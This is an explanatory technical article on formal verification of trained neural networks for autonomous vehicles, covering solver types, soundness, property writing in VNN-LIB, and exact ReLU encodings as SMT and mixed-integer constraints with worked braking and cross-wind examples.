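# Turning Trained Neural Networks into Mathematical Models That Solvers Can Check

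## What it means to give a trained network to a solver

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove mathematically that a trained neural network stays within stated limits. An engineer states the limit, rewrites the network as mathematical constraints and passes both to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. If the solver shows that no input in the stated range breaks the limit, the engineer has a proof. Otherwise, the solver may return an input that breaks the limit, or run out of time. Researchers developed much of the method through work on aircraft collision avoidance. Autonomous vehicles also need verification, since trained networks now do much of the processing between a car's sensors and its steering.

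### The network as a fixed function

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of them a list of numbers. The first layer holds the input (say, the distance and speed of the car ahead) and the last holds the output (say, a braking command). Each number in between belongs to a node. To get a node's value, the network multiplies every value in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The usual choice for that last step is ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. If v is one layer's list of values, W the table of weights and b the list of biases, the next layer is

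max(0, Wv + b)

and the network repeats this, layer after layer, usually leaving out the ReLU at the very end.

A network with one input x and two hidden ReLU nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), computes the absolute value of x if its output y is the sum of the two nodes. The first node equals x when x is positive, the second equals −x when x is negative, and each is 0 otherwise. Larger ReLU networks are also made of linear pieces. Once we know which ReLUs have positive inputs and which have negative ones, the network reduces to a single linear formula, and the full function consists of many such pieces joined together.

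Training adjusts a network's weights and biases until its outputs fit a set of examples. When training stops, these numbers are fixed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the trained network as f(x; θ), where θ is the list of these constants. A solver needs only this formula, and anyone who has the network's file has every number in it, even though nobody can read the network's reasons off the weights. If the manufacturer retrains the network, θ changes and any earlier proof about the network no longer applies.

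### What testing leaves open

A test checks a network's output on one input, but there are infinitely many other inputs between any two tested ones. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the case study in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The developers of ACAS Xu explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that even this many cannot show that a continuous function has no faults.

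A low average error doesn't guarantee that every output stays within a safe range either. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella trained a network to predict one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from its six joint angles. Every training example lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the estimated error was 0.024 metres, which they describe as very satisfactory for this kind of application. Their tool still found an input that pushed the output past 0.55 metres, though the training range and error suggest a maximum of about 0.4 metres. The tool could not prove that every output stayed within the limit until the limit was raised to 0.575 metres.

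To check a property of the form "for every x in region D, the output meets condition P", the solver searches for an x in D whose output fails P. If none exists, the property holds at every point of D, tested or not. If the solver finds one, that input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. For the absolute-value network above, the property "y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1" has no counterexample. If the region extends to 1.2, the solver can return x = 1.1.

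Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish this from falsification, which only searches for violations. Falsification is a good way to find bugs, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists.

A person still has to interpret each counterexample, because the property may be wrong rather than the network. One property checked on the ACAS Xu networks was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample to another property revealed a real error in the network, a disagreement with the original lookup table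 that the developers planned to remove by retraining.

### Solvers and their verdicts

Two families of general-purpose solver fit the task. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula over numbers true. It combines an engine for logic ("and", "or" and "not") with an engine for arithmetic. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Both suit ReLU networks because a ReLU is a choice between two linear cases, which can be written as an "or" in an SMT formula or as a variable that must be 0 or 1 in a MILP. A MILP solver can then check whether the property holds by computing the worst output in the region, since all the other outputs are acceptable if that one is.

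Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every instance of such a problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Practical solvers therefore rely on ruling out most combinations without checking each one.

How far to trust a verdict depends on whether the method is sound and whether it is complete. A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Neither implies the other. Szász and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for counterexamples by trial and returns "true" whenever it finds none. The program is complete because it always reaches a verdict, but its "true" is worthless as a proof. Bound propagation, by contrast, is sound but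 incomplete. It passes the limits on the input through the network layer by layer to compute guaranteed limits on the output. Those limits are often looser than the true ones, so the method may have to answer "unknown".

In safety work, a false proof is more dangerous than an "unknown", and the scoring at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, reflects this. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

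Soundness and completeness are properties of the method in theory, and the program that implements it may fall short of them. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, is complete, yet on one ACAS Xu property it ran out of time for 4 of the 45 networks. Its calculus is also sound, but the program uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding error are not a guarantee.

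### Two routes from network to model

Engineers in this field use "extraction" to mean producing a mathematical model that a solver can analyse, which can be done in two ways. One is an exact encoding, which gives the same output as the network for every input in real arithmetic. This is possible for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Apart from rounding, whatever the solver concludes about the model, including any counterexample it finds, also holds for the network. The drawback is that the model is as large as the network.

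The alternative is to analyse a simpler substitute model g in place of the network f. To prove anything about f this way, the engineer needs an error bound, which is a proof that f(x) and g(x) differ by at most some ε everywhere in the region. Then, if g stays below c − ε, f stays below c. Agreement on ten thousand test inputs would not be enough, because f and g could still differ by more than ε on the untested inputs, which the solver was meant to cover.

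Pulina and Tacchella took this route because their network used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that their solver could not handle exactly. They covered the curve with boxes of width p. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across any box, which determines how tall each box must be. Any limit that holds for the boxes also holds for the curve, but the solver may return a spurious counterexample, an input that breaks the limit in the substitute but not in the network. Their tool therefore runs each counterexample through the original network and, if the violation disappears, shrinks p and tries again. Proving the limit of 0.6 metres took one round, and proving 0.575 took eleven. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* applies the same idea to the size of the network, merging it into a smaller one so that any property proved for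 the small network also holds for the large one.

In computer security, "model extraction" instead means stealing a network. An attacker who cannot see the weights sends the network many inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. An engineer verifying a network already has the weights. The attacker's copy could not serve as a substitute model anyway, because matching the recorded outputs gives no error bound for the rest of the region.

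The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) begins its history of the field with Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then tested the leading SMT solvers of the time on such networks, and according to Katz and colleagues, those solvers could handle at most 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex (2017) built the ReLU into the solver itself and handled networks with 300. It solved all eight simple queries in a comparison with a four-hour limit, while Gurobi, the best of the general-purpose solvers tested, solved three. Other specialised tools soon followed, including Marabou and a group of tools that combine bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits an undecided query into cases. The tools in this group often run on graphics processors. VNN-COMP began in 2020 and ranked thirteen tools in 2026, with α,β-CROWN in first place. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke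 and colleagues, puts the largest networks that such solvers can handle at millions of neurons. Network size is only part of the difficulty, since Reluplex failed on one property of a single 300-node network with a large input region.

### From a requirement to a safety case

Running the solver is one stage of several. Daggitt and colleagues work through a small example in which a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a shifting cross-wind. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of up to 0.25 metres, and a small network takes the last two readings and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, provided the wind changes by no more than 1 unit per time step.

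That requirement concerns the car, but the solver is given only the network, so the work starts with a property of the network. Whenever both readings lie within 3.25 metres of the centre, the output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading must stay between −1.25 and 1.25. Daggitt and colleagues prove separately, in the proof assistant Agda, that a controller with this property keeps the car on the road.

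The modelling stage turns the property and the network into queries. Here the network expects inputs scaled from 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres to one side becomes 0.90625 and 3.25 metres to the other becomes 0.09375. There are two queries, one for each end of the permitted range. Much of the field uses a common file format, ONNX, for the network and a common language, VNN-LIB, for the query.

In the solving stage, the solver returns a verdict on each query. If it finds a counterexample, the engineers return to the network or the property. If it finds a proof, the result moves to the next stage, but the proof covers only f(x; θ) in exact arithmetic. The computer in the vehicle rounds its numbers, and Szász and colleagues show that the order of the additions alone can change a result. The next stage is therefore to compare the model with the deployed software and narrow the claim, either to a specific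 build on specific hardware or to a statement that the property holds with a specific margin.

Trace links, which are typed, machine-readable connections between engineering items, connect the solver's verdict to the requirement behind it and to the exact network and data versions it covers. When one of these changes, an engineer can find out which results no longer apply. The linked results then become part of the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated use. A solver's proof supports one of the many claims in that argument.

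### Where learned components sit in a vehicle

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical layout of an automated vehicle's software as a pipeline. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and velocities. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecast to choose a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking commands. *To New Beginnings* (2025) names Autoware and Apollo as widely used platforms that divide perception into detection, tracking and prediction modules. Any of these parts can be a trained network, but they are very different objects for a solver. A controller like the one in the cross-wind example has two inputs, each with a unit and a meaning, while a perception network may have an input for every pixel.

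The boundaries between the parts are also disappearing. In an end-to-end system, one learned model, or several trained together, turns sensor data into a planned path or even control commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with such a design. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the motive is that separately built modules fit together badly, because a perception module can score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning. End-to-end designs can be harder to verify, since a network that turns pixels into steering may have no intermediate number representing "pedestrian, 10 metres ahead" that a property could refer to.

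Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a second that reasons about unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories. These components exchange learned internal signals, but they also produce explicit objects and road elements that other software can check. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer then tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls that layer "AI-based" too, so a proof about it may also have to deal with a trained network.

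These are a company's accounts of its own product, and neither mentions a solver. The evidence they describe comes from simulation, automated review of driving and road miles. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car and distils them into smaller "student" models that can, so a proof would have to be about the student. The student has its own weights and is a different function, so a property proved for the teacher would not carry over to it without a proved bound on the difference between the two.

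## Choosing the component and writing the property

Only some of the trained networks in a vehicle are good candidates for checking with a solver. Before writing any constraints, an engineer should consider the number and meaning of the network's inputs, its size, its layer types, and whether its requirement can be written as an input region and an output condition.

### Which networks suit a solver

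When choosing a component, its inputs usually matter most. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so "the other aircraft is distant and much slower" can be written as a range of values for each input. VGGNet16, an image classifier in VNN-COMP 2026, takes 150,528 pixel values. No set of pixel ranges corresponds to "a wet road at dusk", so the competition's properties for that network concern small changes to particular photographs.

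Size is a weaker guide to how hard a network is to verify. Ladner and colleagues list networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. They also list vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, which their designers had simplified because transformers are hard to verify. In a trial that led to one of the competition's benchmarks, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 properties of image classifiers, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them. Widening the layers raised the share of timeouts from 6.58% to 14.33% for one classifier but made almost no difference for another, which had been trained to withstand larger changes to the image. Such results are hard to predict, so it makes sense to try a few representative queries before settling on an architecture.

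A network's layer types can rule it out for verification or force a redesign. The vision transformers' designers cut the number of layers and replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed amounts once training ends. In another team's database system, one network's output decided which network ran next. Verification tools could not easily handle this switching, so the team trained a single larger network instead. Changes like these are fine for a vehicle as long as the simplified network is the one that controls it.

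Daggitt and colleagues say that their method needs a clear specification and is therefore hard to apply to computer vision, which makes a pedestrian detector a poor candidate. A controller that sets a car's following distance is a good candidate because its inputs are distances and speeds and its requirements are limits on acceleration. A network that predicts where other road users will go is in between. Its inputs have physical units, but "predict a reasonable path" does not translate into an obvious condition on its outputs.

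### Types of property

Suppose the following-distance controller is a network f that takes the gap to the car ahead, d, in metres, and the car's own speed, v, and the closing speed, r, in metres per second. It outputs an acceleration in metres per second squared, where negative values mean braking. The limits below are only illustrations.

An output range property keeps the command within fixed limits over the whole region D:

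−8 ≤ f(d, v, r) ≤ 3 for every (d, v, r) in D

An "if this situation, then this action" property takes a narrower region and demands a particular response. For example, the car must brake firmly when it is close to the car ahead and closing fast:

if d ≤ 10 and r ≥ 5, then f(d, v, r) ≤ −4

Local robustness is the usual property for image networks. It starts from one recorded input x₀ and requires that small changes leave the answer alone:

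if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of x₀, then f assigns x and x₀ the same class

VNN-COMP's traffic-sign benchmark applies this to three networks that recognise German road signs. It tests each network on three photographs at five values of ε, which gives 45 queries. Proving all 45 would cover the surroundings of at most nine photographs. Local robustness is popular because a person has already labelled the photograph, so nobody has to define "stop sign" in terms of pixels. However, if the network misclassifies x₀, a proof of robustness only shows that it makes the same mistake on similar images. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties.

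An engineer can write all three of these types directly, because each involves a single unknown input. Monotonicity is different. If the gap grows and nothing else changes, the controller should never brake harder:

if d ≤ d′, then f(d, v, r) ≤ f(d′, v, r)

There are now two unknown situations, and the solver has to compute the network's output for both, so the query needs two copies of f. The same goes for a limit on how sharply the command can change between two similar situations:

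if each input differs by at most ε between x and x′, then f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most δ

This is global robustness, and it compares two runs of one network. Comparing two networks on the same input also takes two models:

f(x) and g(x) differ by at most δ for every x in D

Here g could be a retrained version of f, a version with its weights rounded to fewer bits, or a small "student" distilled from a large "teacher".

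A second copy takes much more computation, because the number of ReLU combinations that the solver may face rises from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by fixing one of the two situations. Collins Aerospace did so in a benchmark on estimating how much useful life an aircraft part has left. Its monotonicity properties start from a known data point and shift the inputs by 5% to 20%. The output at the known point is a constant, so one copy is enough, but the proof covers only shifts from that point.

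### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB 1.0 could not declare a second network, so engineers merged several ONNX models into one before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the solver then cannot reuse what it derives about one copy for the other, and that the deployed system does not run the merged file.

They describe three other faults in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants of the language. It had no number types, so a query did not specify whether the solver should treat the network as using exact real numbers or a computer's rounded ones. Nobody had defined exactly which mathematical problem a query stood for, so nobody could prove a solver correct. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues set out its mathematical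 foundations in May 2026.

A version 2.0 query gives its version number, then declares one or more networks, then lists assertions. Without the version line, the cross-wind property from Daggitt and colleagues looks like this, with an "or" joining what were two separate queries:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
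(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (or
  (<= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 2.75)
  (>= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 5.25)))
```

The declaration names the network and gives each of its tensors (arrays of numbers) a name, a number type and a shape. With the type "real", the solver may use exact arithmetic even though the vehicle's computer will round. The engineer supplies the ONNX file when calling the solver instead of specifying it in the declaration. The same query therefore works on a retrained network, but somebody has to record which file each verdict belongs to.

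In the assertions, the operator comes before the values it applies to. X[0] is the current position reading, X[1] is the previous one, and Y[0] is the network's output. The first four assertions restrict both readings to the region. The last is true only if the output breaks the upper or the lower limit.

Together, the assertions describe a counterexample. If some input satisfies them all, the query is satisfiable and the property is false. An unsatisfiable ("unsat") result means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. All VNN-COMP queries follow this convention.

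This convention makes two mistakes easy. If the engineer forgets to negate the output condition, "unsatisfiable" means the network never behaves acceptably. If the input assertions contradict each other, perhaps because of a mistyped bound, the region is empty and the query is unsatisfiable regardless of what the network does. The engineer can quickly check for the second mistake by deleting the output assertion and running the query again. It should now be satisfiable, and the input the solver returns should look like a plausible situation.

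To write a monotonicity query, the engineer declares the network twice and marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first, which requires both to use the same model file. To compare a network with a retrained version, or one with rounded weights, the engineer instead uses "isomorphic-to", which requires the same structure but allows different weights. Both markers let the solver transfer bounds from one network to the other, which Roy and colleagues say greatly improves efficiency. A student network with fewer layers than its teacher would need an ordinary second declaration, without that advantage. A query can also name a hidden layer and constrain its values.

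The new version has spread quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 query. Four benchmarks in the extended track had no version 1.0 form, including one on adaptive cruise control and one on monotonicity in ACAS Xu. Solver support is less complete, and the extended track's results list only six of the thirteen tools.

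Accounts differ on how much arithmetic version 1.0 allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic. The designers of an aircraft-taxiing benchmark worked around this problem by adding a connection to their network that carried the inputs through to the output. Roy and colleagues say that the arithmetic operations are the same in both versions. Since version 1.0 had no formal grammar, the restriction may have come from what each tool's parser accepted.

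### From metres and seconds to scaled numbers

Nothing in the cross-wind query is in metres. To see where its numbers come from, we have to start with the car. In Daggitt and colleagues' model, the car's next position is its current position plus its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. The controller measures neither velocity nor wind, but the distance the car has just moved reveals their sum. If s is the current reading, s′ the previous one and y the network's output, some algebra gives

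next position = (y + 2s − s′) + change in wind + sensor errors

The wind changes by at most 1. The error in s counts twice and the error in s′ once, so together they add at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, so the property limits the part in brackets to 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25. The region covers readings within 3.25 metres of the centre, because the car can be up to 3 metres away and the reading can be off by 0.25.

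The network takes scaled inputs, with −4 metres mapped to 0 and 4 metres mapped to 1. A reading s therefore reaches it as x = (s + 4)/8, which means s = 8x − 4. Substituting this for both readings gives

y + 2s − s′ = y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4

where x₀ and x₁ are the scaled current and previous readings. The limits of −1.25 and 1.25 become 2.75 and 5.25 once the 4 moves to the other side.

This takes a few lines by hand for two inputs. With hundreds of inputs, slips become likely, and the solver has no way to catch them. It would return a valid proof of the wrong property. Daggitt and colleagues call the problem the embedding gap, and they split the full proof into three claims to show where it lies:

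1. Any controller that satisfies the property in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that satisfies the property in scaled numbers also satisfies it in metres, once the scaling is added.
3. This particular network satisfies the property in scaled numbers.

Proof assistants such as Agda suit the claim about the car, and solvers suit the claim about the particular network, but neither suits the claim about scaling. Solvers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code, and someone using a proof assistant would have to write out the scaled property by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. Engineers usually write the specification three times, once each for the training software, the solver and the proof assistant, and rely on their own judgement that the versions agree.

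In the Vehicle language, engineers write the property once, in metres, and include the scaling as an ordinary function. The compiler then rewrites every physical quantity in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, using standard methods for eliminating variables from linear equations and inequalities, and sends the resulting queries to the solver Marabou. It also converts counterexamples back to physical units, so an engineer would see a violation at x₀ = 0.75 as a reading of 2 metres. The compiler also turns the same specification into a training penalty, a number that grows as the network moves further from satisfying the property. Training with the penalty doesn't guarantee the property, so the solver still has to check the trained network. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translations for training and for the solver are sound, but they haven't proved this for the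 export to the proof assistant.

Vehicle does not extend what Marabou can solve. Vehicle accepts only linear constraints, so a property cannot directly express braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. It also rejects properties that mix "for every" with "there exists", such as "for every obstacle there is a speed at which the network steers around it". VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a query to multiply two variables, but solvers do not have to support this.

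When writing a property, it is easier to overlook time than distance. The cross-wind query contains two readings but doesn't specify the time between them. That interval appears only in the model of the car, which adds velocity directly to position because each step lasts one unit of time. If the manufacturer ran the controller twice as often, the query and its result would stay the same, but the claim about the car would no longer follow from them.

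### Tracing requirements for a lane detector

The cross-wind example is a toy, as its designers acknowledge. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) also try to derive a network's safety requirements from the vehicle's, for a function that keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway. A trained network detects lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane's centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

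The vehicle's outline must stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For the perception software, this means the error in the estimated offset must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The tracker may fill in missing markings from earlier frames for at most 0.94 seconds. A matching limit of 94 frames suggests that the camera runs at 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 metres.

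One level down, Shahbeigi and colleagues write requirements for the lane detector as a component. A conventional requirement would be that the detector outputs the positions of lane markings whenever they are visible. Their template adds slots for the driving context, a metric, a threshold, the number of frames, a probability of failure and a confidence level. They then turn these requirements into targets that a developer can train towards:

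- The network's accuracy is at least 0.889.
- Its recall, the share of real markings that it detects, is above 0.910.
- Its precision, the share of its detections that are real, is above 0.995.
- The mean squared error in the position of correctly detected markings is below 0.66 metres.

A table links each target to the requirement above it and to the reasoning for the step.

Those links let readers challenge the numbers, and two of the links look weak. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the network may fail on at most 2.7% of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then set the target at 0.889, which allows about four times as many failures. They cite other safeguards in the design and validation results but give no calculation. The error target is meant to enforce a limit of 0.66 metres, but mean squared error is in square metres, so a value of 0.66 corresponds to a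 typical error of about 0.81 metres. Because the target is an average, it also doesn't limit the error on any single frame.

None of the four targets can become a solver query. Accuracy, recall and precision are shares of the images that a car captures on real roads, and engineers estimate them from a test set. A query would need a region of pixel values that contains every image with visible lane markings, and nobody knows how to write one. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself, into smaller domains such as sun and rain, and add them one at a time until the whole is covered. This is a sensible way to organise test data, but a domain such as rain is no easier to define as a region of pixel values.

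An engineer could still use the 0.66-metre limit to check the next step in the pipeline, the steering controller, if that were a small network. The query would allow the estimated offset to be wrong by up to 0.66 metres, just as the cross-wind property allows for a sensor error of 0.25. The proof would then rely on the perception software meeting its requirement, and the evidence for that would have to come from tests. The requirement also tolerates larger errors for up to 143 frames at a time, so the engineer would need a separate argument about what the car does during those frames.

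### What a query over the network cannot establish

However carefully an engineer writes the query, a proof about the network leaves these claims to other kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Why the proof leaves it open | Where evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right | A solver treats a limit of 1.25 and a mistyped limit of 12.5 in the same way | Hazard analysis and review by people who know the vehicle and the road |
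| The region covers real driving | The cross-wind proof gives no guarantee for a reading of 3.3 metres | Recorded driving data, and checks on the road that inputs stay inside the region |
| "Pedestrian" has a definition | The network's inputs are pixel values, and no known formula picks out the images that show a pedestrian | Labelling rules, human labellers and statistical tests |
| The whole vehicle is safe | The query includes only the network, without the road, the wind, the brakes or the other software | A proof about the closed loop, simulation and road tests |

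## Translating the network exactly into constraints

A VNN-LIB query refers to its network only by name, so the weights in the ONNX file have to be translated into equations and inequalities before a solver can work on the query. For a ReLU network, this translation can be exact, and it works one layer at a time.

A made-up braking network with two hidden nodes is small enough to translate by hand:

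```
h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y  = h₁ − 0.5·h₂
```

Here x₁ is the gap to the car ahead and x₂ is the closing speed, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The output y is the strength of braking. The property is that the car brakes with a strength of at least 0.25 whenever it is close to the car ahead and closing fast:

y ≥ 0.25 for every x₁ from 0 to 0.3 and every x₂ from 0.6 to 1

### Sums become equations and ReLUs become choices

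Each hidden node gets two variables, z for the weighted sum that enters the ReLU and h for the value that leaves it. The trained weights and biases are constants, so each sum becomes one linear equation: z₁ = x₂ − x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Each ReLU adds a choice: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. Katz and colleagues wrote each ReLU as an if-then-else in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. Once the engineer has declared the variables as real numbers, the braking query looks like this:

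```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 0.3)))
(assert (and (<= 0.6 x2) (<= x2 1.0)))
(assert (= z1 (- x2 x1)))
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= z1 0.0) z1 0.0)))
(assert (= z2 (- (+ x1 x2) 1.0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (>= z2 0.0) z2 0.0)))
(assert (= y (- h1 (* 0.5 h2))))
(assert (< y 0.25))
```

The expression (ite c p q) means "p if c holds, otherwise q". As in VNN-LIB, the last line negates the property.

Writing such a translation takes little code, but it is easy to get wrong. In a blog post, Zucker trained a network with one input and 45 ReLUs to imitate a polynomial. He rebuilt it in a few lines of Python for the SMT solver z3 to check whether the network and the polynomial ever differ by 0.5 or more. The training library stores its weight tables with rows and columns swapped, which he noticed only because his layers had different sizes and Python reported an error. With layers of equal size, z3 would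 have analysed a different network without warning. An engineer can catch such mistakes by fixing the inputs at a few test values and comparing the solver's value for y with the original network's output.

### A ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

In a MILP, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 takes the place of the "or". Suppose we already know limits l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u everywhere in the region, with l below 0 and u above it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the ReLU as

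```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
a is 0 or 1
```

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. The third inequality becomes h ≤ u, which rules nothing out because z never exceeds u. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z cannot be positive. The last inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which rules nothing out because z is never below l.

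All four inequalities are necessary. If the engineer leaves one out, the solver can choose values that the network never produces:

- Without h ≥ 0, h can be negative when z is.
- Without h ≥ z, h can be 0 when z is positive.
- Without h ≤ u·a, h can be as large as z − l when a = 0.
- Without h ≤ z − l(1 − a), h can be as large as u when a = 1.

Optimisation researchers call this the big-M formulation because its constants must be big enough to stop a constraint from having any effect. According to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), this formulation is still the most popular way to model ReLU networks.

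Some ReLUs don't need the variable a. If l is 0 or more, the ReLU is active throughout the region and the single equation h = z replaces the five lines. If u is 0 or less, the ReLU is inactive and h = 0. Only an unstable ReLU, whose input can be negative or positive within the region, needs all five lines.

### Solving the braking example

The first step is to find l and u for each node. The sum z₁ = x₂ − x₁ is smallest when x₂ is at its minimum and x₁ is at its maximum, which gives l = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The opposite extremes give u = 1 − 0 = 1. Since z₁ is never negative, the first ReLU is always active and h₁ = z₁.

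The sum z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 runs from 0 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 to 0.3 + 1 − 1 = 0.3. The second ReLU is therefore unstable, with l = −0.4 and u = 0.3. The complete model is

```
0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.3
0.6 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
z₁ = x₂ − x₁
h₁ = z₁
z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
h₂ ≥ 0
h₂ ≥ z₂
h₂ ≤ 0.3a
h₂ ≤ z₂ + 0.4(1 − a)
a is 0 or 1
y = h₁ − 0.5·h₂
minimise y
```

The solver minimises y because MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as y < 0.25. If the smallest y is at least 0.25, the property holds.

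With only one unstable ReLU, there are two cases to solve. If a = 0, then h₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The output is

y = x₂ − x₁

This is smallest when x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.6. These inputs add up to 0.9, so they belong to this case, and y = 0.3.

If a = 1, then h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The output is

y = (x₂ − x₁) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 0.5x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 0.5

A large x₁ and a small x₂ minimize y. With x₁ = 0.3, the smallest x₂ allowed in this case is 0.7, which gives y = 0.35 − 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.4.

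The smallest output in the whole region is therefore 0.3, and the property holds with a margin of 0.05.

A missing constraint can produce a false counterexample. In this example, if the engineer forgot the line h₂ ≤ z₂ + 0.4(1 − a), the solver could choose x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.6, a = 1 and h₂ = 0.3. It would then report y = 0.15 as a violation, although the real network outputs 0.3 for those inputs. Running the network once on those inputs would expose the mistake. A wrong bound is more dangerous because it can remove real inputs from the model. With u = 0.2 instead of 0.3, the model would exclude every input that makes z₂ greater than 0.2, and the solver would miss any counterexample among them.

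### Why loose bounds slow the solver

Bounds that are too wide keep the model correct but make it slow to solve, because of how a MILP solver begins. The solver first lets *a* take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. The minimum of this relaxed problem is never higher than the true minimum, so if it already meets the property's limit, the proof is finished and the solver doesn't have to consider the two cases separately.

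In the braking example, the relaxed minimum is about 0.236, when x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.6 and a is about 0.43. That is just below the limit of 0.25, so the solver has to split. With the safe but loose bounds l = −10 and u = 10, the relaxed minimum would have been −2.175. Loose bounds hardly matter with one unstable ReLU. With several hundred, the solver may have to fix many of them before the relaxed minimum rises above the limit, and the number of combinations grows with each one it fixes.

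The simplest way to compute l and u is interval arithmetic, the method used above, which takes the worst value of each input separately. It gives the tightest possible bounds for the first layer, but its bounds for later layers can be looser because it ignores that nodes share inputs. For the braking output, h₁ is at least 0.3 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. But h₁ is 0.3 only when x₂ = 0.6, and h₂ is 0.3 only when x₂ = 1, so the two extremes cannot occur together.

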